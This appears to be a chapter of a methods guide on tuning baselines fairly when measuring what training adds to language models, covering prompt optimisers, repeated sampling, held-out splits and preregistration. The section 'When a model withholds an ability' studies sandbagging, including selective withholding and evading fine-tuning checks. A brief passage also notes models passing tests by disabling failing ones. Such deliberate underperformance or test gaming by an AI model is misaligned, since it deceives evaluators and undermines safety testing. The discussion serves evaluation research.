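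Four of the models had been fine-tuned for Verilog. One of them, VeriThoughts-7B, was trained on worked solutions verified with formal methods. The table compares its pass@10 on the VeriThoughts benchmark with that of two Qwen2.5 models of the same size, all with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (%) | VeriThoughts-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own | 80.1 | 82.0 | 95.6 |
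| Structured fields | 83.7 | 84.3 | 79.0 |
| Structured fields, reasoning first | 84.8 | 88.5 | 67.9 |
| Rewrite the specification, then answer | 83.8 | 89.6 | 70.4 |
| Rewrite the specification, reasoning first | 80.1 | 85.3 | 56.3 |

With the benchmark's own prompt, the fine-tuned model leads Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen2.5-7B by about 14 to 16 points. When all three models get structured fields and reason first, which helps the other two, the fine-tuned model trails by 17 to 21 points. A team that tuned one prompt on a general-purpose model and used it for every model would conclude that fine-tuning had badly hurt performance. When each model gets its best prompt, the fine-tuned model leads Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by 6 points and Qwen2.5-7B, which scored its best 86.0% with worked examples, by about 10. Strong prompting therefore closed roughly half of the gap for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and two fifths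 for Qwen2.5-7B.

Collini and colleagues think the fine-tuned model overfitted to one way of answering and lost some of its ability to follow other instructions. But part of the loss might come from how the answers were checked. When they asked GPT-5 mini to rewrite the specification first, its pass@1 on the VeriThoughts benchmark fell from 92.5% to 51.4% because the model added a test program that made the checker fail. Removing that program brought the score back in line with the other results. They did not fully analyse the fine-tuned model's errors, so some of its rejected answers may also have contained working circuits.

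Unlike VeriThoughts-7B, the VeriReason models benefit from structured prompts. They were fine-tuned on worked examples and then trained with GRPO, using rewards from circuit tests. The next table shows each VeriReason model's pass@10 minus that of the Qwen2.5-Coder model of the same size, which is presumably its starting model.

| Size and benchmark | Both with the benchmark's prompt | Only the Qwen model with its best prompt | Each with its best prompt |
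|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, VeriThoughts | +5.0 | −2.4 | +12.5 |
| 7B, VeriThoughts | +4.7 | −2.9 | +3.3 |
| 3B, Verilog Eval | +8.4 | +6.2 | +14.9 |
| 7B, Verilog Eval | +9.7 | −0.7 | +1.7 |

If only the Qwen model gets a better prompt, training appears useless in three of the four cases. When each model gets its best prompt, the trained one leads in all four. For the 3B models, that lead is larger than under the benchmark's prompt, so a comparison using the default prompt understates the gain from training. For the 7B models on Verilog Eval, better prompting removes most of the apparent gain. Each model's best prompt was chosen on the same questions used to score it, so all of these scores are probably slightly too high.

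Collini and colleagues also ran GEPA on Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4.1 nano. GEPA's prompts did no better than the hand-built structured prompt with reasoning, and a larger search made them more detailed but did not raise scores. The researchers conclude that prompting has a "capacity ceiling", because no instructions can supply knowledge of circuit design that a model lacks.

Prompting may have a ceiling, but a failed search is weak evidence for it. In the main experiment, the search used 100 training problems and 25 validation problems, all from a third benchmark. With 25 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 10 points, so the optimiser could easily miss a prompt that was five points better. VeriThoughts-7B's lead is stronger evidence for a ceiling, because it remained even when the prompt for each Qwen model was chosen from ten.

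### Matching the inference budget

Repeated sampling can recover much more of a training gain than a new prompt can, but it takes more computation each time someone uses the model. The inference budget is the computation used to answer one question. It depends on the length of the prompt, the number and length of the replies, and the work of choosing among them.

Comparing N answers from the starting model with one from the trained model shows how many attempts the starting model needs to match the trained model's single attempt. This helps a developer decide whether to pay once for training or keep paying for extra samples. Testing whether training still helps a user who can make N attempts requires giving both models N attempts and the same selection method.

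A baseline that samples repeatedly must choose among its attempts without access to the correct answer. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts is correct, which is equivalent to having a perfect selector. A model that guesses at random on four-option multiple-choice questions has a pass@16 of 99%, even though its guesses give no information about which option is right. Pass@10 on the VeriThoughts benchmark has the same problem in practice, because the checker compares each circuit with a finished reference design, and an engineer who already had that design would not need the model.

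Some tasks come with a checker that people can use. A programmer may have tests that the code must pass, and a proof assistant can verify a proof without a reference proof to compare it with. The starting model should then have access to the checker, provided that the trained model does too and that running the checker counts toward the budget.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report results that show how much the selector matters. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, sampling 16 answers per problem. The voting scores below are averages of their results for the four years.

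| Method | Starting model (%) | Trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 10.0 | 19.3 |
| Majority vote over 16 answers | 16.7 | 25.8 |
| 16 answers and a perfect selector | 30.0 | 40.0 |

With 16 attempts and a perfect selector, the starting model scores well above a single answer from the trained model. With a majority vote, which unlike a perfect selector can be used in practice, it recovers about 70% of the training gain. When both models get 16 attempts and a vote, the trained model leads by 9.2 points, almost exactly its lead with one answer each, so voting helped both models about equally. On a test of only 120 problems, 9.2 points is 11 problems, so the close match between the two leads is partly luck.

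Matching the number of attempts also leaves computation unequal, because the trained model's answers averaged 6,504 tokens and the starting model's 3,248. Matching total tokens instead would give the starting model two answers for each one from the trained model. Two answers are of little use in a vote, because a disagreement ends in a tie. The extra tokens would help if the starting model had a good checker to choose between the two answers, or if it used the tokens to reason for longer on a single answer.

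The trained model's advantage disappears with a perfect selector and a very large number of attempts. In a separate run with more samples, Zhang and colleagues found a pass@256 of 61.6% for the starting model and 61.4% for the trained one. This result is relevant to whether training created new abilities, but it is little help in choosing which model to use, because picking one correct answer out of 256 can be as hard as solving the problem.

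### Borrowing the trained model's choices

Another way to improve the starting model is to change how it samples answers. Zhang and colleagues tried power sampling, which favours answers that are already likely by raising the probability of each whole answer to a power, in their case the fourth. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Lowering the temperature instead sharpens the choice of each next token, without accounting for how probable the rest of the answer will be.

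Power sampling repeatedly proposes changes to parts of the text and accepts or rejects them according to their probability, because it is impossible to list every possible answer. On MATH-500, this raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after reinforcement learning. Across the three starting models tested, power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the training gain.

Power sampling brought no consistent gain on the harder AIME problems. With the 4B model, it scored 9.6% on the 2024 competition, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling, and 13.8% on the 2025 competition, about the same as greedy decoding. It also increased the share of replies without a final answer from 12% to 22%. All methods had the same limit of 8,192 tokens, and power sampling might do better with a longer one.

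Zhang and colleagues recovered far more of the gain by combining the starting model with the trained one. Their program samples each token from the starting model unless the two models have different most likely tokens, in which case it takes the trained model's first choice. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the average score on the AIME problems rose from 10.00% to 18.44%. The trained model alone scored 19.32%, so the combination recovered 90.5% of the gain, with a 95% interval from 77% to 109%.

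Answers from the mixture averaged 6,217 tokens, so the trained model supplied about 250 tokens in a typical answer. The starting model continued from each of these tokens, so an early one could change everything it wrote afterwards. The mixed answers were also nearly twice as long as those the starting model wrote alone. The 4% share of tokens is therefore not evidence that training contributed only 4% of the improvement, or that the starting model needed only a small change.

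The mixture requires the trained model at every step, so it is not an untrained baseline. Running it also takes more compute than running the trained model alone. Zhang and colleagues use it only to find out where the gain arises. It shows that the starting model can produce most of a successful solution when the trained model makes certain decisions, but a tuned baseline would have to make those decisions without the trained model.

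The researchers tested how much of this help a simple rule could replace. The trained model usually begins its answers with "Alright", and forcing the starting model to do the same raised its score to 13.23%, which recovered 35% of the training gain. Forcing this opening counts as elicitation, but the researchers chose the word after seeing the trained model's answers. A baseline frozen before training could include it only if an ordinary prompt search had found it. The longer opening "Alright, I" scored 11.61%, and repeated evaluations of the unaided starting model ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3%, so the true effect could be smaller than 35% of the training gain.

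Copying other visible habits of the trained model made the starting model perform worse. The trained model writes "Wait" about six times per answer, often before checking its work, while the starting model rarely does. Rules that forced the starting model to write "Wait" at likely places lowered its score to 4.5%, and adding the "Alright" opening lowered it to 0.3%. In a sample of successful answers, most of the borrowed tokens were ordinary words, and only about 2% were such openings or pauses. Checking at the right points seems to matter much more than using the words that usually accompany checking.

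### Best-of-N for image models

In best-of-N sampling, a model produces N answers and a separate program keeps one. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, used this method to measure how many images from the original model are needed to match one image from the same model after reinforcement learning. The model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which generates images from text. Its reward during reinforcement learning came from a program that detects objects and checks their number, colour and position.

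Bhatnagar tuned the baseline's guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt shapes the image. He tried four values on separate prompts and chose the one that gave the starting model its highest best-of-16 score. Before generating any test images, he fixed this value, the picker, the budget of 16 images and the main statistical test. The picker was a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, and was not used in the final scoring.

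| Method | Correct images, starting model (%) | Correct images, trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One image | 41.2 | 68.0 |
| Best of 16, with the practical picker | 58.8 | 77.8 |

These scores cover 398 prompts and count an image as correct only if two automatic judges accept it. With 16 attempts per prompt, the starting model recovered about two thirds of the training gain but still scored 9.3 points below the trained model with one attempt. Doubling the starting model's attempts to 32 added only 1.5 points. When both models had 16 attempts, the trained model led by 19 points.

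A perfect picker would have needed only about 7.5 images from the starting model to match one from the trained model. The starting model produced at least one correct image among its 16 for 75.6% of the prompts, so a large part of the remaining gap was due to the picker. Even the program that supplied the training reward was a worse picker than the vision-language model on the prompts where both could be used.

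The results behind this average differed sharply between prompts. About a fifth of the prompts specified a position, such as one object to the left of another. Each figure in the table below is the share of selected images from the starting model that people judged correct, minus the share for single images from the trained model.

| Who selected the starting model's image | All prompts (points) | Without a position | With a position |
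|---|---|---|---|
| Practical picker, 16 images | −5.5 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| Larger practical picker, 16 images | −2.3 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| Picker that knows the automatic verdicts, 32 images | −4.8 | +4.1 | −40.5 |
| A person, 8 images | 0.0 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

For prompts that didn't specify a position, repeated sampling recovered the whole gain. A person who looked through three images from the model before training found a correct one about as often as a single image from the trained model was correct. For prompts that did specify a position, a person found a correct image among eight only 52% of the time, while a single image from the trained model was correct 92% of the time. Training would therefore have looked much more valuable on a test set with more position prompts, and unnecessary on one with none.

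The result from human selection may favour the starting model, because one judge looked at its images one after another and could stop at the first acceptable one. This possible advantage makes the model's large deficit on position prompts more convincing. Rewording those prompts might still reduce the deficit, since a search could tune more than guidance and selection.

Bhatnagar also found that the two automatic judges distorted the comparison in opposite directions. One judge detected objects, much as the reward program did. It accepted 90% of the trained model's correct images but only 79% of the correct images selected from the starting model, so it made the training gain look too large. The other judge was a vision-language model, like the picker. It accepted 35% of the wrong images that the picker had selected but only 19% of the trained model's wrong images, and its scores showed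 no gap between the two methods.

The second bias comes from the selection itself. A picker that selects the image it rates highest out of 16 will sometimes select a wrong one by mistake, and a similar judge is likely to make the same mistake. A judge that is quite accurate on random images can therefore be unreliable on selected ones. Bhatnagar recommends using a judge that resembles neither the reward nor the picker, or having people check the selected images.

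Selection works much better when the request contains everything needed to check the result. Bhatnagar also tested a version of the model trained to draw a specified text. The prompt states the text, so a program that reads text in images can check each image against the prompt without any hidden information. When this program picked the best of about six images from the starting model, its pick matched a single image from the trained model. Only an automatic judge scored that test.

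The choice between training and best-of-16 also depends on how often people will use the model. On the hardware Bhatnagar used, generating one image takes 1.75 seconds, and best-of-16 takes 28.7 seconds including the picker. If training takes 1,000 GPU-hours, it breaks even on computation after about 134,000 prompts. The owner of the training code estimates that this model needed about 2,000 GPU-hours, which would double the break-even point. Below the break-even point, best-of-16 uses less computation overall but still produces fewer correct images.

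When each model had up to 128 attempts, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the starting model did not, and the reverse was true of 3. Bhatnagar then gave the starting model 1,024 attempts at each of the 20, and it solved half of them. Eight of the ten it still failed combined a position with unusual colours, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza.

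## Tuning the baseline without overfitting it

A short or careless search for better settings can leave the baseline too low, and reporting the score on the questions used to choose a prompt can make it too high. Researchers can avoid both errors by setting aside some questions for the final test, fixing faults in the test itself, searching within a stated limit, and only then scoring the chosen settings on the questions they set aside.

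### Dividing the questions

In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, nine countries and the European Union recommend dividing the questions into three sets that don't overlap. Evaluators study an exploratory set, perhaps two to five questions, by hand to see how the model behaves. They compare prompts and other settings on a tuning set, typically 70 to 80% of the questions, and keep the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score. The International Network counts tuning on the final questions among the most common and most damaging mistakes in elicitation.

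According to a footnote, these percentages are a rule of thumb, and the absolute size of a set usually matters more. A benchmark with 12,000 questions doesn't need 9,000 of them for tuning. One with 30, like the AIME, would have only six to nine left for evaluation, each worth at least 11 percentage points. A team would do better to tune on earlier years' competitions.

Reserving a quarter of the questions for evaluation often leaves too few for a before-and-after comparison. With a 500-question benchmark, that leaves 125, and a score near 50% on 125 questions has a standard error of about 4.5 points, too large to establish whether training added five points. Many benchmarks come with separate training questions, and tuning the baseline on those leaves the whole test set for evaluation.

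Information can leak between the tuning and test sets even if they share no questions. If a benchmark contains several versions of one problem with different numbers, a worked example in the prompt could reveal the method for a test question, so all the versions belong in the same set. The AI Security Institute's checklist for elicitation experiments covers both leakage and differences between the tuning and test questions.

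### Checking and repairing the test

Before searching for a better prompt, researchers should try to reproduce a published score for the starting model. A much lower score may mean, for example, that the company serving the model has compressed its weights, shortened the permitted context or applied the wrong chat template. The International Network suggests using the exploratory set for this check, but five questions can reveal only a drastic fault, because the score has a standard error of about 22 points. Running a few hundred tuning questions under the published settings is much more informative. Matching the published score shows that the software works, but that score may itself come from a poor prompt.

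The next step is to read the replies that the readout marked wrong. They can reveal misread instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals that an average score hides. Some replies marked right need reading too, because models occasionally pass by finding the answer online or disabling a failing test, which would inflate the baseline. If there are too many replies to read, a program or another model can label them, provided someone checks a sample of its labels against a person's.

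Not every failure deserves a repair. Evaluators who test AI agents for dangerous abilities have a useful way of deciding:

| Kind of failure | Examples | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The software cuts off the instructions; the model refuses; it submits unchecked work with plenty of tokens left | Fix it wherever it occurs |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult concept; it loses track of earlier information | Try to improve it on the tuning questions, then accept what remains |
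| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Look for a good compromise on the tuning questions, or fix it wherever it occurs |

A failure is probably spurious if an attentive person with no knowledge of the subject could spot it and one fix would work for nearly every task. Repairs can stop once no spurious failures remain and there has been a serious attempt to fix each of the five most common other causes, even if new ones keep appearing. These categories come from experience, and no experiment has confirmed them.

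They also serve a different purpose. Someone estimating a model's most dangerous performance may reasonably repair a spurious failure during the final test, or even count the attempt as a success. Doing this for a baseline would favour the starting model unless the trained model were treated the same way. It is safer to make the repairs on the tuning questions and test both models with the repaired software.

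A prompt should be judged by how many correct answers it produces, and a readout by how often it agrees with a person who has read the replies. A parser that accepted any reply containing the right number would raise the score, but the score would no longer measure correctness. The International Network recommends scoring every model by the same rules, while allowing prompts and sampling settings to differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance.

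NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted similar voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, and invited comments on it in January 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). A response from researchers at Princeton University, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), lists the draft's principles for designing an evaluation: comparability, resemblance to real use, cost control and "performance optimization", NIST's term for elicitation. The Verilog results showed that comparability and performance optimisation can conflict.

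The draft also covers debugging, recording the settings, and testing how sensitive a score is to them. The Princeton researchers also want evaluators to run each task several times, including with reworded instructions, because a single run can considerably overestimate or underestimate an agent's performance. A prompt search is especially prone to this error because it keeps the highest-scoring result.

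When its researchers search for better prompts, the AI Security Institute asks them to run a pilot study, choose the type of analysis, report failed attempts as well as successful ones, and try every prompt technique that might help. Trying every technique is impossible, so the team needs a rule for when to stop, such as after 200 prompts or after three consecutive rounds that each add less than a point on the tuning set, whichever comes first.

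### How a prompt optimiser works

People can run the search by hand, but a program can try many more prompts. MIPROv2 first runs the model on training questions and saves successful attempts as possible worked examples. A language model then drafts several sets of instructions from information about the task. Finally, MIPROv2 tests combinations of instructions and examples, using the scores so far to predict which untested combination will score best.

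GEPA has a language model rewrite the prompt after reading earlier attempts, and can give the model comments on them such as "the move was illegal". It chooses which prompts to develop further by their results on individual questions as well as their average score. Suppose prompt A solves questions 1 to 6 out of ten, B solves 1 to 5, and C solves only 9 and 10. GEPA keeps C despite its having the lowest score, because no other prompt solves those two questions and C's instructions might improve A. It can drop B, which solves nothing that A doesn't.

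Both programs need labelled questions, many runs of the model being tuned, and a second model to write prompts. Someone also has to write the comments GEPA uses, or write code that generates them.

### What the searches find

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compared six optimisers on eight models. The study used 559 chess puzzles for tuning and another 559 for testing. Each model received a position and a list of legal moves, and solved a puzzle only if it found every move in the solution. The starting prompt was one sentence asking for the best move, plus formatting instructions for the models that write text. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved, averaged over three runs.

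| Model | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA | Best optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | 8.6 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 10.6 | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | 14.5 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 33.0 | 27.0 | 33.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | 30.1 | 31.5 | 31.7 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | 29.9 | 32.2 | 32.7 |

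Jev, Qwen, DeepSeek and Flash Lite each improved significantly with at least one optimiser. The largest gain was 7.57 points. MIPROv2 worked far better than GEPA on Flash Lite but left five of the eight models below their starting scores. For Luna, the best any optimiser did was return the original prompt. A search should therefore keep the default prompt as a candidate, and using two different optimisers is a sensible precaution.

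The figures in the last column are slightly too favourable, because they come from whichever optimiser scored best on the test puzzles. Lesort and colleagues ran each optimiser with its recommended settings and did not equalise budgets, so the table doesn't show which optimiser is best for a given budget. The study cost about $800, or less than $6 for each of its 141 optimisation runs. Models that write long replies would cost more to tune, but it is hard to justify leaving a baseline untuned at these prices.

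The largest gain from a search may come early. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) showed several models ten attempts by gpt-oss-20b at a task and asked them to write a better prompt for gpt-oss-20b. One of the prompt writers was a 9-billion-parameter model that they had trained for the job with reinforcement learning. The table gives gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on puzzles (Enigmata), difficult reasoning problems (BIG-Bench Extra Hard) and planning tasks with stacks of blocks (PlanBench). The default scores are calculated from the gains the paper reports.

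| Prompt writer | Enigmata (%) | BIG-Bench Extra Hard (%) | PlanBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (default prompt) | 34.8 | 15.3 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8 | 23.0 | 43.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4 | 22.2 | 58.1 |
| Trained prompt writer | 51.6 | 27.5 | 46.6 |

On PlanBench, the default was the benchmark's official prompt, which includes the rules and a solved example. Rewriting it once raised the score about elevenfold. Each model then revised its own prompts after seeing new attempts, and almost all the further gains were under three points. The exception was the small model before its training, which started with weak PlanBench prompts and gained about nine points by revising them.

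Scores may level off like this because the prompt writer has reached its limit, even if gpt-oss-20b has not. When all the prompt writers revised the same ten Enigmata prompts, the trained prompt writer added 9.6 points and GPT-5.6 Sol added only 2.8. A team that plans to stop the search when scores level off could first give the best prompt to a different model, or to a person, for another attempt.

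Researchers know less about why some edits fail. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) analysed 2,095 successive prompt revisions made by MIPROv2 on eleven benchmarks. GPT-4o rated each prompt for qualities such as clarity and redundancy, and Gong and Wen compared revisions that increased a quality with revisions that did not. On multi-step tasks, revisions that increased redundancy did 6.0 points worse than those that did not, and revisions that encouraged the model to monitor its reasoning did 6.2 points better.

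Only these two of the 60 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Optimisers also change several things at once, so neither result isolates the effect of one kind of edit. Redundant material seemed to help on commonsense questions, but that result was not significant after the correction. The maths benchmarks started at an average of 97%, leaving almost no room for improvement. The evidence is too weak to support general rules for writing prompts, but it suggests tuning separately for each type of task and including some short prompts among the candidates.

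### Tuning an agent

An agent works towards a goal over many steps, so its settings include its scaffold, which is the software that manages its tools, its memory and when it stops. In a 2026 case study, Claude Opus 4.6 had to develop a prompt that would make another model write poems that a hidden judge would rate highly. It could request a limited number of ratings from the judge. By default, it often submitted its work with many of these ratings unused.

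Changing the prompt and the scaffold together roughly doubled the agent's score at every budget tested. The new prompt included statements that the judge's taste was learnable and that near-perfect scores were possible, along with a recommendation to try very different ideas. The new scaffold replaced the agent after each submission with a fresh copy that received the files and a summary. With the largest budget, rejecting submissions until the agent had used 95% of its ratings worked less well, because the agent used up the rest by re-rating old prompts in large batches.

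An agent's score under default settings may therefore depend as much on when it stops as on what it can do. But the better settings also use more tokens. In one comparison, the versions that regularly cleared the agent's memory used about 2.4 times as many tokens as the new prompt alone. Telling the agent that near-perfect scores are possible also gives it information that a real user might not have. These settings can still be used in a baseline, provided that the trained agent gets the same token allowance and hints.

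### Why the best tuning score is too high

Suppose a team tries 20 prompts, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and scores each on 100 questions. If the errors are independent, each score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the winning prompt will score about 59% on average, but only 50% on new questions.

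The average excess grows slowly with the number of prompts and shrinks with the number of questions:

| Prompts tried | 100 questions (points) | 400 questions (points) | 1,000 questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 9.3 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 4.0 |

Researchers usually test every prompt on the same questions, which reduces the problem. If those questions happen to be easy, every prompt benefits and none gains an advantage. When the scores of any two prompts correlate at ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). If any two of the 20 prompts get the same result on 90% of questions, ρ is 0.8 and the excess falls from 9.3 points to about 4.2. That is still large enough to hide a modest training gain, so the reported baseline should come from the evaluation set.

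Noise also makes the search pick worse prompts. Suppose the true accuracies of the 20 prompts vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the errors are independent. With 100 questions each, the winner scores about 11 points above average, but its true accuracy is only about 3 points above average. With 400 questions, it scores about 7 points above average and its true accuracy is about 4 points above, so the team gets a better prompt and a less inflated score. To save money, the team could test all 20 prompts on 100 questions and then retest the best four on several hundred others from the tuning set.

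Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, give a formula for judging whether prompts really differ. The expected variance of the measured scores is the variance from randomly sampling replies plus the variance of the prompts' true scores. In the example of 20 equal prompts, sampling alone produces a standard deviation of about 4.9 points, so a spread of that size would be no evidence that any prompt was better than another. The formula treats the questions as fixed, so testing on separate questions is the only way to detect a prompt that truly suits these 100 questions but not the next 100.

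One study compared 16 prompts on a model with 4 billion parameters. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, scores differed between prompts by much more than the sampling noise, and optimising the prompt raised the score. On the 2024 AIME, the noise was larger than the differences between prompts, and neither the study's own optimiser nor GEPA improved the score.

When Gao and colleagues tested prompts on more AIME problems, the prompts' scores moved closer together, because a prompt that helped on one problem often hurt on another. They therefore searched using only the two problems that best separated good prompts from bad, and found a prompt that also helped on other reasoning benchmarks. A small, selected set like this can be used to generate candidate prompts for a baseline, but the final prompt should be chosen using ordinary tuning questions, because the reported score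 will be an average over ordinary questions.

### What makes the search fair

If training used 1,000 labelled questions, the prompt search should have access to the same 1,000, both for scoring prompts and as worked examples. Otherwise, a difference between the trained model and the baseline might reflect which one had more labelled data. The search should not use the trained model's replies, because a prompt that copies them gives the baseline some of the effect of the training being tested.

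The team should also declare the search budget in advance: the number of settings, model calls, labelled examples and hours of human work. Human hours are the easiest to forget, and running a standard optimiser for the baseline for one afternoon doesn't match months of refining a prompt around the trained model.

Prompt search needn't use as much compute as training, even when both models get equal search budgets. A training run may generate hundreds of thousands of replies, far more than most prompt searches can use well. The team can fix a series of search budgets in advance, use the tuning set to choose the best prompt at each, and plot the chosen prompts' evaluation scores against compute. If the curve flattens well before search uses as much compute as training, the baseline has had a reasonable chance. If it is still rising when the budget runs out, the remaining gap is only a provisional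 estimate of what training added.

### Missed prompts and prompts that teach

No search can try every prompt, so a better one may always exist. The best of six optimisers run directly on DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 16.3% on the chess puzzles, but the model scored 17.6% with a prompt tuned for Jev, a much weaker player. Part of that lead may be luck, because Lesort and colleagues chose the borrowed prompts by their scores on the test puzzles. The result is still a reason not to assume that the best prompt found is the best possible.

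The objection limits what researchers can conclude, but they can still claim that training beat the best prompt found in a search of stated size. If the trained model's settings are held fixed, a better prompt for the starting model could only reduce the gain. Apart from sampling error, the measured gain is therefore an upper limit on training's advantage over perfect prompting. The objection is stronger against a default baseline, which amounts to a search of one prompt. A second search by someone who hasn't seen the first is a good check. If it finds a much better prompt, the first search was inadequate.

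Another objection, which has some merit, is that a long or learned prompt is itself a form of training. A prompt with 100 worked examples can teach a model a rule it did not know, and a soft prompt comes from the same kind of gradient updates as ordinary training. Even a short prompt can be the result of a lot of learning, so length is a poor guide to whether a prompt counts as training. Singhal and colleagues, for example, trained their prompt writer by having it write 12,800 trial prompts for each benchmark and rewarding each one according to its results on ten questions.

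How much task knowledge a baseline prompt may contain depends on the claim being tested. If a laboratory claims that it had to change the weights to reach a certain score, any prompt is a fair baseline, however much knowledge it contains, because prompting leaves the weights unchanged. If the laboratory claims that the starting model already had the ability, the prompt should add as little knowledge of the task as possible. Format instructions, or examples with random labels, meet that condition better than a page of chess advice. Reporting separate scores for plain instructions, a few examples, a fully optimised prompt and a soft prompt would let readers apply their own standard.

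### When a model withholds an ability

A prompt search assumes that the model will show what it can do once it understands the request. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines this assumption for safety tests. A model might perform below its ability because it is averse to harmful tasks, imitates human writers who would have done worse, or is sandbagging (deliberately scoring low to appear less capable).

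Developers who conclude that prompting reveals a model's full ability must list the plausible ways it could underperform, then show that training has removed most of them and that the rest are unlikely. Redwood Research applies this argument to a "helpful-only" model, one trained to assist with any request. Such training can remove a general reluctance, because the reluctance also appears in the training tasks. It may not correct a model that withholds only a few strategically important abilities, since tasks that require those abilities may never come up in training.

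Selective withholding is risky for a model. If it fails on only a few tasks, the gap in its abilities may look suspicious, and if it fails on many, ordinary training is more likely to correct it. But evaluators can notice the gap only if they know roughly what score to expect. Redwood Research thought that models at the time were probably not capable of such targeted sandbagging, but this needs fresh evidence for each new generation.

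If the starting model withholds an ability, training could remove the withholding and raise the score above the baseline as if the model had learned something new. More prompts may not help, since the model could withhold the ability under all of them. Redwood Research instead proposes fine-tuning the model on the particular task, which penalises it for underperforming. This changes the weights, so it belongs beside the tuned baseline as a separate control. If a little fine-tuning on a few examples produces most of the gain, the starting model probably already had the ability.

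Fine-tuning can also fail to reveal that a model is withholding an ability. If evaluators train a model on five of ten dangerous tasks and test it on the other five, training never penalises a model that withholds only on one of the test tasks. A model may also be able to distinguish human demonstrations from its own text, and so imitate the demonstrations well in training but still underperform when it writes its own answers. A careful prompt search is usually enough for an ordinary base model and a school maths test, since there is little reason to suspect withholding. But if a capable model is being tested for dangerous abilities, a low tuned baseline shows only that the search failed to bring the ability out.

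## What to fix and record before training starts

A well-tuned baseline can still mislead if the team chooses it after seeing the trained model's results. In the earlier example with prompts A and B, the same two models differed by 8, 11 or 19 points, depending on which prompt each model got. A team with all those scores could publish the 19-point difference without misreporting anything. Freezing the prompt, the scoring and the comparison in writing before training starts removes that choice.

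The choice of metric matters in the same way. If training has no effect and the team tests five unrelated measures at the two-sided 5% level, it has about a 12% chance of finding at least one significant improvement. Teams can bias their results without being dishonest, since people look for a fault in the parser when a result disappoints them and tend not to when it pleases them. If the prompt search was poor, the baseline will still be weak even if the team fixed it in advance.

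Medical researchers and psychologists call this practice preregistration. Carro, Burnell and colleagues adapt it to AI in *PREP-Eval*, a protocol with six phases. Evaluators file their goals, methods and analysis plan in a time-stamped repository before they collect any data, then add a report explaining every departure from the plan. Carro and colleagues say that preregistration tends to reduce false positives in other sciences. They apply the protocol to five existing AI studies and a hypothetical one, but these examples cannot show whether following it would have changed the results. A choice between two face-recognition systems is the closest to a before-and-after comparison among the examples on the project's web page, *PREP-Eval v1.0*.

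### What goes into the plan

Published results often lack the details that a frozen baseline needs. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score, such as the temperature or the prompt template. Model names can also be ambiguous, since different sources listed results under "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4".

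The table lists what to freeze. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file.

| Item | What to write down | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | A hash of the weights, or the provider and dated version of a hosted model | Comparing with a different or degraded copy |
| Full prompt | Every character the model receives, including the chat template and worked examples | Small changes in wording or spacing |
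| Sampling settings | Temperature, top-p, length limit, stop sequences, reasoning effort, samples per question | Giving one model more room or more attempts |
| Parser or judge | The parser's code, or the judge's version and prompt, and how to count unreadable replies | Changing what counts as correct |
| Question sets | The questions in each set, with a hash of each file | Dropping awkward questions |
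| Code commit | The commit, library versions and hardware | Silent changes in software |
| Search log | Every setting tried, its tuning score and the reason for rejecting it | Hiding how unequal the searches were |
| Main comparison | One difference, one metric and one statistical test | Picking the most flattering result |
| Smallest gain of interest | The gain below which the training would not be worth having | Celebrating a trivial gain, or using too few questions |
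| Number of training runs | How many, with which random seeds, and what counts as a failed run | Reporting only the lucky run |
| Checkpoint rule | How to choose among the versions saved during training | Picking the version that suits the test |

A commit is a saved state of a code repository, and its identifier changes if any file changes. If the prompt and the parser are in the repository, one commit identifies the exact version of both. The model weights and any hosted judge need their own entries because the commit doesn't cover them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also asks evaluators to record whether the model's safeguards were on and to keep full logs of replies and judgements. If a team later finds a fault in the parser, it can rescore the baseline from the saved replies.

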